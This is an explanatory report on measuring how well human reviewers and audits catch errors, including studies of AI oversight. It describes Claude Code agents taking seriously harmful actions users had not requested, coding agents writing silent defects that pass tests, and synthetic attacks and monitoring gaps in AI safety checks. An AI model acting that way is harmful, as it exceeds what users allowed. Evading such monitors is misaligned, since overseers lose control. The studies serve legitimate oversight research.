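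Suppose two offices each receive 12 planted errors and 12 clean controls. The north office rejects 9 of the errors and 6 of the controls, while the south office rejects 8 of the errors and 1 of the controls. The north office has the higher catch rate (75 percent against 67), but its false-alarm rate is 50 percent, compared with 8 percent in the south. Signal detection theory, which studies how people distinguish a signal from noise, combines the two rates in one score:

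d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here h is the catch rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve (0 for 50 percent, about 0.67 for 75 percent). A reviewer who rejects cases at random scores about 0. The north office scores about 0.7 and the south office about 1.8. The south office therefore seems much better at telling wrong flags from correct ones, although 24 cases per office is a small sample.

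### Airport screening

Airports have tested baggage screeners in this way for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the US Federal Aviation Administration's plans for threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records how screeners respond. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, they examine the bag again without the added picture, in case it contains a real weapon.

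*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed almost 1.2 million projected threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Airports typically add these images to 1 to 4 percent of bags, and the rate here was 2.9 percent. The average catch rate started below 90 percent and rose over the four years.

Telling a good screener from a weak one takes many planted threats. Buser and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in scores that reflected real differences between screeners, like the coefficient φ in the classroom studies. On average, a screener had to see 125 threats in half a year for this share to reach 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. It took 214 threats to reach 0.8, the recommended minimum when a low score has consequences for the individual, and 481 to reach 0.9. By the formula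 for φ, these figures imply that the error variance of a single planted threat was about 54 times the variance between screeners. Each threat produces only a hit or a miss, and some threats are much harder to see than others. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends pooling results and using a large, representative set of threats.

The benefits agency could not test individuals this thoroughly. Twelve planted errors a month come to 144 a year, or about five for each of its 30 caseworkers. If caseworkers differ about as much as screeners do, less than a tenth of the variation in their scores would reflect real differences. The agency should therefore report one catch rate for the whole office and not rank its staff.

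Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted how well screeners detect real objects by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79 percent of these items. The odds of catching an item were nearly 50 percent higher for a screener whose score on projected threats was one standard deviation higher.

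The airport's data could not provide a false-alarm rate, because the system counted all rejected bags together, including those with oversized bottles of liquid. Some airports instead use prepared images of whole bags, so they can include bags without a threat as controls.

Organizations can also fail to carry out the tests properly. The US Congress's audit office, GAO (2016), found that airports had not sent all their projection results to the national database as required, partly because of incompatible software. The airport security agency later acted on GAO's recommendation to fix this. GAO also reported that the agency had judged the pass rates from one of its covert testing programs unreliable.

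### The dangerous-command experiment

Anthropic used a planted error to compare human approval with the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did not run the dangerous command.

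The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
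| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The "allowed" column matters to any company that wants people to catch what an automated check misses. Of the 116 commands that the check missed, testers stopped 6, or about 5 percent. If their successes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone.

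Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate did not change. Repetition probably made the testers less careful. Airport screeners show a similar but smaller effect. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research center, describes a study in which detection of projected threats dropped by 2 percent after ten minutes of heavy workload and then fell faster as the shift went on.

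However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 percent figures come from different people. Testers who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts, and the later group may have included more of these testers. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the planted prompt would appear in a session.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. Developers might read prompts more carefully when their own files are at risk, or less carefully when they are hurrying to finish and have already approved thousands of harmless commands. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting auto mode. The outside vendor recorded the responses, but Anthropic decided what to report.

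Anthropic does not report the false-alarm rate, or how often the testers and the check blocked harmless commands. This is the most important missing figure, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent in this experiment. At one customer, Gusto, the check blocked something in about 10 percent of sessions, but Anthropic does not say how many of those blocks were mistaken. These gaps make it hard to judge how good the check is, but they do less to explain why people approved 86 percent of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous.

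### The heart-sound trial

A single planted error cannot show whether reviewers would notice an AI system getting worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether people notice such a decline. The researchers call all 48 participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers told them the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation.

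The researchers had edited the recommendations so that they were correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as another sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so answering correctly always meant rejecting the recommendation, and the catch rate was also 58 percent. In the first block, the physicians would have scored 90 percent by accepting everything, so they must have rejected at least 9 percent of the correct recommendations. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable.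 When asked directly about changes, 18 reported it.

Half of the physicians had to record their own classification before they saw the recommendation. This did not help them catch errors, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to. In the last block, this group was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the accuracy of the group's initial answers did not decline significantly during the trial. From the second block on, the initial answers were more accurate than the final ones, so physicians were giving up correct answers to follow wrong recommendations.

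This weakens the argument for step 2 of the agency's procedure, in which caseworkers record a view before seeing the score, but it isn't a strong enough reason to drop the step. Each group had only 24 people, and the system failed faster and more completely than most real ones would. The physicians also had little information beyond the recording, whereas a caseworker who disagrees with a score can go back to a payslip. Step 2 also lets an evaluator count how often caseworkers had the right answer and then abandoned it.

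Evidence from other medical tasks is less clear. The randomized study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found signs that doctors may rely too much on wrong suggestions, but the comparison was inconclusive. It recommends testing future systems with incorrect suggestions.

### Silent defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined what people do before they miss an error. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a defect that made the automatic tests fail. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the tests. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

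Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 percent. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed the mistake. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

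| Stage | Silent defects that reached it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| The participant checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| The participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognized the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two by inspecting and editing the code directly. A scoring sheet that recorded only whether someone had made an extra check would show 92 percent adherence. The biggest drop came between making any check and making one relevant to the task. At the benefits agency, the equivalent would be a caseworker who opens the payslip but never compares the earnings with the limit.

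The fix rate also varied greatly with the choice of defect. Participants fixed 75 percent of the billing defects but only 8 percent of those in the hardest task, so an evaluator who had planted just one of these defects would have reported a misleading catch rate. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that short tasks with planted defects do not reproduce the scale or uncertainty of real software development.

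### Planted errors may be easier to spot

Planted errors may stand out in ways that natural ones don't. Researchers raised this concern about airport screening tests from the start. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) sets out a study to compare screeners' performance on real and fictional threats.

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine images based on 600 projected threats from an airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it. This made threats easier to find, but the overall effect was small. Without such flaws, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8 percent instead of 11.7 percent. Simple bags made a bigger difference. Excluding them lowered the detection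 rate by about 10 percentage points, and a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag.

Buser and colleagues also found that screeners caught a smaller share of the real items used in covert tests than of projected threats. They warn against assuming that a screener who detects 90 percent of projected threats will detect 90 percent of real ones.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by checking planted cases before using them. The agency could mix them with real claims and ask a few experienced caseworkers who won't take part in the test to pick out the fakes. If the caseworkers do better than chance, the planted claims need more work. Planted errors can also be too hard to catch, particularly if the evaluator tries to make them clever. When planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones, a high catch rate is not very reassuring, but a low one is especially worrying.

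### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are less likely to find something when it rarely appears. Buser and colleagues trace this effect through several earlier experiments on visual search. A planted-error test makes errors more common, so it may improve the reviewing it is supposed to measure.

One reason may be that people search less when they expect to find nothing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who balances the time spent checking against the cost of missing an error. Let q be the error rate that the reviewer expects, and q₀ the rate below which checking is not worthwhile. If the reviewer's expectation is correct and q is above q₀, the model implies that

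catch rate = 1 − q₀/q

Suppose q₀ is 0.1 percent. A reviewer who expects errors in 0.3 percent of cases would catch 67 percent of them. If planted errors raised the rate to 3 percent and the reviewer adjusted to it, they would catch 97 percent. The model is simplified, and Lijo tested it only on an AI reviewer. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate.

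The coding study provides some evidence about people. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six participants, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

Good detection is possible even when targets are rare. Airport screeners caught close to 90 percent of projected threats that appeared in fewer than 3 percent of bags. Unlike Anthropic's testers, the screeners were trained to find threats, knew that planted ones would appear, and got immediate feedback.

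An organization can reasonably deal with the effect by either planting errors at close to their natural rate and waiting longer for a result, or keeping a higher rate permanently, as airports do partly to keep screeners alert. In the second case, the measured catch rate applies to reviewers who always work with planted errors in the queue, and it may not last if the program ends.

### Reviewers may learn the test

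Reviewers can also get better at the test without getting better at their work. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the airport's catch rate rose because screeners became more skilled or because they had seen the same images before. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images each year. In the coding study, participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their first-round results. One participant said an unexpected failure made them think there might be "a trap in the questions".

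The usual remedy is to replace planted cases regularly and keep some in reserve. For example, when the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's automated check with synthetic attacks, it shared some of them so that Anthropic could improve the check, then retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The improved check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those that the earlier version had caught.

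Immediate feedback can also lead a screener to conclude wrongly that a bag is safe because the suspicious object in it is not a projected threat. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend continuing covert tests with real objects. The agency should likewise remind caseworkers that most wrong flags will be real errors, not planted ones, and that nobody will point them out.

### The cost of deception

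Reviewers may resent being deceived, and a caseworker who assumes that every strange claim is a test may stop reporting real problems. The size of these effects is hard to judge because Buser and colleagues and Riz à Porta and colleagues measured how well screeners detected threats, not how they felt about the tests.

Some of the deception is unnecessary. Airport screeners know that the system projects fake threats, but not when. The agency can announce its program, explain how it will use the results, and consult staff before it begins. This may make caseworkers somewhat more careful, but it is fairer to them, and they would probably find out about a secret program anyway.

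Punishing individual caseworkers for their scores would do more damage. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, and the EU requires extra training for those who fall below a threshold. At the agency, a caseworker who catches 80 percent of errors in the long run would still have about a one in four chance of missing two or more of any five. Discipline would also give caseworkers a reason to warn each other about planted claims.

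### Natural failures as unplanned tests

An organization can avoid deceiving reviewers by studying errors that its AI system has already made. These errors are realistic, and reviewers handled them without knowing that their responses would be studied. Suppose a software update causes the system to misread payslip dates for two weeks and wrongly flag 50 eligible claims. After engineers correct the fault and rerun every claim from those weeks, the evaluator knows which flags were wrong and can check how caseworkers handled them. If caseworkers rejected 20 of the 50 wrong flags, their catch rate was 40 percent.

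The list of errors must not depend on the reviewers or on appeals. If the agency knew only about the wrong flags caseworkers had reported, the catch rate would be 100 percent by definition. The agency also cannot choose when natural failures happen or what kind they are, and it has to put things right for the people affected.

Anthropic looked at natural failures in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not report how many harmful actions users stopped, so these figures are not catch rates. Users also chose their own settings, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

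Natural failures can also help an evaluator judge whether planted errors are realistic. If caseworkers catch 75 percent of the planted errors but caught only 40 percent of the claims with misread dates, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot. The evaluator could then base the next set on the misread payslips.

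## Sampling cases, calculating a score and auditing the result

Planted errors and past faults show how many mistakes reviewers catch. To find out how often reviewers follow the written procedure, an evaluator has to score ordinary cases, and few organizations can score them all. Software can check some steps from a log, but a person has to judge whether a caseworker's reason names a fact from the file. *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System* (Holtrop, Miller and colleagues, 2020) reports that rating 184 recorded sessions of a parenting program took 380 hours. The benefits agency will therefore have to score a sample of its claims and work out how much it can infer about the rest.

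### Choosing the claims

In a simple random sample, every claim has the same chance of selection. To draw one, the evaluator lists the flagged claims from the AI system's scoring log, which includes any that never reached the review queue, and has a computer pick 60. The evaluator should draw the sample after caseworkers have decided the claims, so that nobody knows in advance which ones to handle carefully. If a file is missing, the evaluator should record that and not replace the claim with an easier one.

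A random sample may contain too few of the rare cases. Suppose caseworkers disagree with the AI system on 40 of 400 flagged claims. A random sample of 60 will include about six of these disagreements, which is too few to show how well the agency handles them. In a stratified sample, the evaluator divides the claims into groups and draws from each one separately, for instance 30 disagreements and 30 agreements.

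The overall score has to weight each group by its share of all claims. If caseworkers followed the whole procedure in 40 percent of the sampled disagreements and 60 percent of the sampled agreements, the simple average is 50 percent. But disagreements make up only a tenth of the claims, so the correct estimate is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 60, or 58 percent.

Evaluators may also want to examine suspicious claims, such as those a caseworker finished in eight seconds. This helps them find problems but doesn't reliably show how common those problems are. The agency can check both suspicious and randomly chosen claims if it calculates its score from the random sample alone. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator that inspects the auditors of listed companies, chooses some audits at random and others because they look risky. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB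 Inspections* (2021) warns that the results therefore do not represent a firm's audits as a whole.

### Scoring 60 claims

Suppose the evaluator draws a simple random sample of 60 claims from one month's 400 and scores them on the agency's five steps.

| Step | Claims it applied to | Claims where it was fully done | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the file | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| 2. Record a view before seeing the score | 60 | 42 | 70% |
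| 3. Compare the view with the score and decide | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| 4. Give a reason specific to the case | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 5. Refer disagreements to a supervisor | 6 | 3 | 50% |

In the sample, the steps applied 246 times and caseworkers completed them 210 times, so average adherence is 85 percent. But caseworkers completed every applicable step in only 33 of the 60 claims, so full adherence is 55 percent. The 36 missed steps were spread over the other 27 claims.

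The step rates alone do not determine full adherence. If the same few claims had contained most of the failures, full adherence could have been as high as 70 percent with the same numbers in the table. The evaluator therefore has to keep the results for each claim, not just the column totals.

The partial scores show that in 15 of the 18 failures at step 2, the caseworker saved a view in time but gave no ground for it. In the other three, the caseworker recorded no view, so those claims also fail step 3 and are excluded from the count for step 5.

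### One figure or several

The same results give several possible headline figures. Steps 1 and 3, which the agency considers essential, were both done in 95 percent of claims. The average over all applicable steps is 85 percent. The average of the five rates in the table is 79 percent, because it gives six disagreements as much weight as 60 opened files. All of these figures are arithmetically correct, so a manager could pick the most flattering one after seeing the results. To prevent this, the agency should choose its headline measure before anyone scores a claim.

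An average score across the steps of a procedure can hide a step that is often missed. *Improving fidelity of implementation of self-administered pulse oximetry and remote patient monitoring* (Roberts, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) examined a program in Honduras in which nurses phoned high-risk COVID-19 patients every day and referred those with warning signs for in-person care. Some patients also received a blood oxygen monitor. The program enrolled 98.9 percent of eligible patients, the nurses completed 97.7 percent of calls, and 97.7 percent of patients with a monitor said they used it. But only 28 of the 100 patients referred for in-person care went.

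The calls were supposed to get patients to a doctor when their condition worsened, but most of the referred patients never went. Averaging the four figures gives 81 percent, which would hide this failure. Roberts and colleagues reported each component separately because they knew of no validated way to combine them and thought separate figures would give program staff more practical guidance. For example, nurses had failed to refer patients after 8 of 116 calls with warning signs, so the team retrained them and added prompts to the electronic form. The team could not have identified those changes from a drop of a few points in an overall score.

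The benefits agency could similarly publish the rate for each step, with full adherence as the headline figure because the agency requires caseworkers to follow all five steps. But full adherence counts a missing ground as heavily as an unopened file, and it penalizes long procedures. If staff complete each step 90 percent of the time and their lapses are unrelated, they will complete all of a five-step procedure 59 percent of the time and all of a ten-step procedure only 35 percent. The agency therefore shouldn't use full adherence to compare offices that follow different procedures.

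### How far off the sample could be

Another 60 claims from the same month would probably give a slightly different result. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a proportion p from n independent cases, a common approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.55 and n = 60, the margin is 0.126, so the interval for full adherence runs from about 42 to 68 percent. The agency can be fairly confident that caseworkers skip at least one step or do it wrong in about a third of claims or more. It can't yet say whether they follow the whole procedure more often than not. Halving the margin would take about four times as many claims. For step 5, where caseworkers made three of six referrals, an exact calculation gives an interval from 12 to 88 percent, too wide to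 be of much use.

The approximation breaks down for step 1, because there were no failures and the formula gives a margin of zero. Lijo uses an exact formula for this situation. After k cases without a failure, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k

If an evaluator finds no failures in a sample of 60 claims, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 5 percent. If caseworkers left one file in 20 unopened, a sample of 60 would still contain no unopened files about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, caseworkers would decide 20 claims in a typical month without opening the file. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the evaluator would need 299 claims without a failure.

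All these calculations assume that the claims are independent, but a caseworker who skips step 2 on one claim will probably skip it on the next. AI code reviewers were similarly consistent in Kwon's test, where 21 of the 32 combinations of reviewer and case gave the same result in all three runs. The study's scorer also checked 178 statements by the reviewers and found no errors, but Kwon declined to cite the usual upper limit of about 2 percent on the error rate because the statements were not independent.

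Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, which for groups of equal size is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of claims per caseworker and ρ is the correlation between claims handled by the same caseworker. Suppose ten caseworkers handled six of the sampled claims each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 2.5, so the 60 claims carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. The interval for full adherence widens to between 35 and 75 percent. If the sample instead had two claims from each of 30 caseworkers, it would be worth about 46 independent claims, and the interval would run from 41 to 69 percent. It is better to score a few claims from every caseworker than many from a few.

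### Deciding whether an office meets a standard

Sometimes an agency only needs to know which of its offices require attention. Public health programs often use lot quality assurance sampling for this. *Are Patent Medicine Vendors Effective Agents in Malaria Control?* traces the method to factories in the 1920s, where a supervisor would test a few light bulbs from a batch and reject the whole batch if too many were defective. Health researchers adopted it in the mid-1980s, treating a district or clinic as the batch.

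The evaluator chooses a good level of performance, an unacceptable level, and a sample size, then finds the number of failures that best distinguishes the two levels. In a vaccination survey in Niger, *Whom and Where Are We Not Vaccinating?* set the levels at 90 and 70 percent coverage. Researchers sampled 30 people from each group and accepted the group if no more than five of them were unvaccinated.

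The agency could use the same rule for its offices, with full adherence in place of vaccination. The binomial distribution gives the chance that an office will pass:

| Share of claims in which the office follows the whole procedure | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 55% | 0.1% |

Thirty claims are enough to distinguish a very good office from a bad one, but an office at 80 percent could easily pass one month and fail the next with no change in its work. *Improved assessment of mass drug administration and health district management performance* likewise notes that the method may classify areas between the two levels either way. A manager should look more closely at an office that fails, but shouldn't use the results to rank offices.

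The evaluator also has to decide whether it is worse to pass a bad office or to fail a good one. *Lot quality assurance sampling to assess coverage and compliance*, a survey of drug distribution in Fiji, set the risk of passing a poorly covered area lower than the risk of failing a well-covered one, because wrongly passing an area was more dangerous for the people living there. The same choice makes sense for the benefits agency, since leaving claimants exposed to wrong refusals is worse than wasting some staff time.

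Small samples also let evaluators act on a result quickly. Pezzoli and Kim (2013), in *Monitoring health interventions*, describe checks during the last three days of a meningitis vaccination campaign in Niger. Each day, the team sampled 16 people in the area with the lowest reported coverage. *Intervene before leaving* describes checks on 20 areas in Sierra Leone before a measles campaign ended. Five failed, and vaccinators could still go back to them. An agency that scores 30 claims in the first week of a new procedure can similarly correct problems before they affect a year of decisions.

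Independent samples can also contradict official figures. *Contributing factors to declining vaccination campaign quality and resurgence of polio cases* (Larik, Kakar and colleagues, 2026) examines polio campaigns in four districts of Pakistan. Administrative records showed average yearly coverage of at least 94 percent from 2021 to 2024. After each campaign, surveyors visited at least six randomly chosen clusters of ten households in each sampled area and looked for the ink mark that vaccinators put on a child's finger. The share of areas that met the 95 percent standard fell from 91 percent in 2021 to 70 percent in 2023. In 2024 the districts had 14 polio cases, after three years with none. Larik and colleagues think the decline in campaign quality probably contributed, although their data can't rule out other causes.

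### Whether two scorers agree

A score is also unreliable if it depends on who did the scoring. The agency can test this by having two people independently score the same claims. The percentage of claims they agree on is easy to calculate but can be misleading when nearly every claim passes.

Suppose two scorers judge step 4 on 100 claims. Each passes 90, and they agree on 90. If both had passed 90 percent of the claims at random without reading them, they would still have agreed on about 82 percent, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

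κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low figure reflects real disagreement about which claims failed. Both scorers failed the same five claims, but each also failed five that the other had passed, so the second scorer confirmed only half of the failures the first one found.

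Kappa depends on how common failures are. If each scorer had passed only half of the claims and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80. An evaluator should therefore publish the counts as well as kappa, so readers can see where the scorers disagreed.

In a trial of their rating system, Holtrop and colleagues found 15 items on which agreement was poor, and revised them where necessary. They also required each trainee rater to score at least six sessions and reach a set level of agreement with a lead rater. One trainee never met this requirement, and they didn't use that person's ratings. They kept checking the raters regularly after training, because raters can gradually become stricter or more lenient.

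It also helps to keep scorers from knowing what result to expect. Verschuur, Huskens and Didden (2019), in *Effectiveness of Parent Education in Pivotal Response Treatment*, had observers score videos of parents without knowing whether each video was recorded before, during or after the parents' training. If the agency has just retrained its caseworkers, the evaluator should mix claims from before and after the retraining and hide the dates.

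### Testing design and operation

Financial auditors have long checked whether other people's checks take place. They call any procedure that prevents or catches errors a "control", and they ask whether it is well designed and whether it operates effectively. A control is well designed if it would do its job when competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as written. It operates effectively if such people do carry it out that way. According to Governance Authority's *Internal Control*, a reference entry for compliance staff, internal auditors evaluate both.

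An AI oversight procedure can fail in its design or in its operation. A rule that lets caseworkers see only the AI system's score is badly designed, even if they follow it perfectly. A rule requiring them to read the claimant's documents may be well designed, but it isn't operating if they skip the reading. Fidelity scores mainly measure operation. Auditors of service companies, such as payroll processors and cloud providers, issue two types of report. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six months or a year. A company that advertises an audit of its human oversight may have had only the design audited.

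To test how a control operates, auditors can ask staff, watch them work, inspect documents or repeat the control themselves, which is called reperformance. The PCAOB's standard on internal control ranks reperformance as the strongest of the four and says that asking is not enough by itself. At the agency, an auditor would take a claim that a caseworker has already decided, read the file without seeing the score or the decision, decide the claim and compare the result with the caseworker's decision. Lijo recommends a similar blind check of finished work in studies of AI-assisted tasks.

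Reperformance can find problems that a scoring sheet misses. Suppose an auditor repeats ten of the 33 fully adherent reviews and in one of them finds a second payslip that puts the claimant below the earnings limit. The caseworker had opened every document, recorded a view and cited a real fact, so the review passed every step, but the decision was wrong. Unlike planting errors, reperformance uses real claims and doesn't require deceiving the caseworker. However, no one knows the right answer beforehand and the auditor may be mistaken, so a third person should settle disagreements.

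The PCAOB's guidance on signatures applies closely to AI oversight. Many companies rely on a manager to review and sign estimates or accounts, and auditors used to test that review by looking for the signature. In a 2013 practice alert, the PCAOB's staff told auditors that a sign-off alone provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. Someone can sign without reading, as the studies of surgical checklists also found. Auditors need to know what the manager compared, how large a discrepancy would have prompted questions, and what happened when one turned up.

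Auditors have found this advice hard to follow. Compliance Week's *All Management Review Controls articles* notes that the PCAOB saw some improvement in its 2018 inspections but kept management review controls as a priority for 2019. The PCAOB's *Root Cause Analysis* (2024) still used poor testing of management reviews as its example of an audit deficiency.

### Who should do the measuring

An internal team is the cheapest option, and it knows the software, the exceptions and whom to ask. But its members may report to the managers whose offices they score. Kwon cites the AI risk framework of the US standards body NIST, under which regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. For the agency, this would mean that neither the caseworkers nor their supervisors do the scoring.

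Internal measurement can still be honest. In Honduras, the people who ran the monitoring program also documented it, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the records. Yet the same team uncovered the worst result. At first, 52 of the 100 referred patients had either reported seeking care or had no known outcome. Staff could have protected their reputation by stopping there, but they searched for medical records and phoned patients when they found none, and 24 patients then said they hadn't gone.

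Outside auditors don't depend on the office manager for promotion, but the client pays their fee. An auditor who reads the policy and interviews two managers can charge much less than one who reperforms hundreds of reviews, and a client that only wants a certificate may prefer the cheaper audit. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the White House's AI accord, calls for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Established auditors have a commercial interest in such rules, but the risk of undercutting is plausible.

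Even in financial auditing, which has detailed standards and a dedicated regulator, the PCAOB, auditors sometimes give opinions without sufficient evidence. The PCAOB found this in about 40 percent of the company audits it inspected in 2022, up from about 34 percent in 2021 and 29 percent in 2020. Because the PCAOB chooses many of these audits for their risk, the rate for all audits is probably lower. A later PCAOB staff update reported that deficiencies were "leveling off" at the largest firms. Auditing of AI oversight is much newer, and nobody publishes a comparable failure rate for it.

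Regulators can demand records and penalize organizations that refuse, and they don't need the organization's business. Firms inspected by the PCAOB have no influence over which of their audits it selects. But a regulator can examine only a small share of cases, and may do so long after the decisions were made. For most organizations, it makes sense for an internal team to score claims every month, an outside auditor to reperform some of that work each year, and a regulator to inspect the auditors. The outside auditor should draw its own sample from the full log, because a client that chooses the claims can largely determine the result.

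Outside checks can find things an organization has missed. In October 2026, for example, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI has since extended that coverage.

### The AI companies' promised auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are about to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement they signed with the White House in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves".

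The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to several, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

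The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. In January they could review the design of planned controls and help make the standards specific enough to test. They couldn't yet say much about whether new controls operate effectively, because judging that takes months of records. If a company announces a successful audit early in 2027, readers should check whether it covered only design.

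The most useful audits would test a random sample of the steps that people are supposed to carry out, such as reviewing alerts or approving an AI agent's actions. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Until the framework is binding, a company that dislikes an auditor's methods could presumably hire another auditor.

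### When the score becomes a target

People who know how a score works can raise it without doing the job better, especially if their pay or reputation depends on it. Kwon describes three ways that a reported result can improve when the work hasn't: leaving out awkward cases, choosing a lenient test of completion, and treating related cases as independent. The evaluator at the benefits agency could easily do the first by setting aside ten of the 27 failed claims because their logs were incomplete, which would raise full adherence from 55 percent to 66 percent (33 out of 50). Kwon's remedy is to treat a result as incomplete until someone has audited what it left out.

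The polio campaigns in Pakistan had a more serious version of this problem. The ink mark on a child's finger was supposed to prove that the child had been vaccinated, but Dawn's *Fake polio markers highlight risks to Pakistan vaccination drive* reported that parents who distrusted the vaccine had obtained the markers and used them on their own children. Officials said health workers sometimes colluded. Daily Excelsior's *The world nearly beat polio*, an Associated Press investigation, also described workers marking children who had received no vaccine. The World Health Organization's polio director told the reporters that the program had "robust monitoring and evaluation processes".

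Most district administrations claimed to have reached 98 percent of children, according to Dawn's *Anomaly detected in polio vaccination data*. The prime minister's representative for polio eradication asked why the virus was then turning up in the sewage of seven major cities. He wanted independent sampling to decide whether a campaign had succeeded. But the samplers also looked at finger marks, which parents or vaccinators could fake with a marker pen, while sewage tests were much harder to fake.

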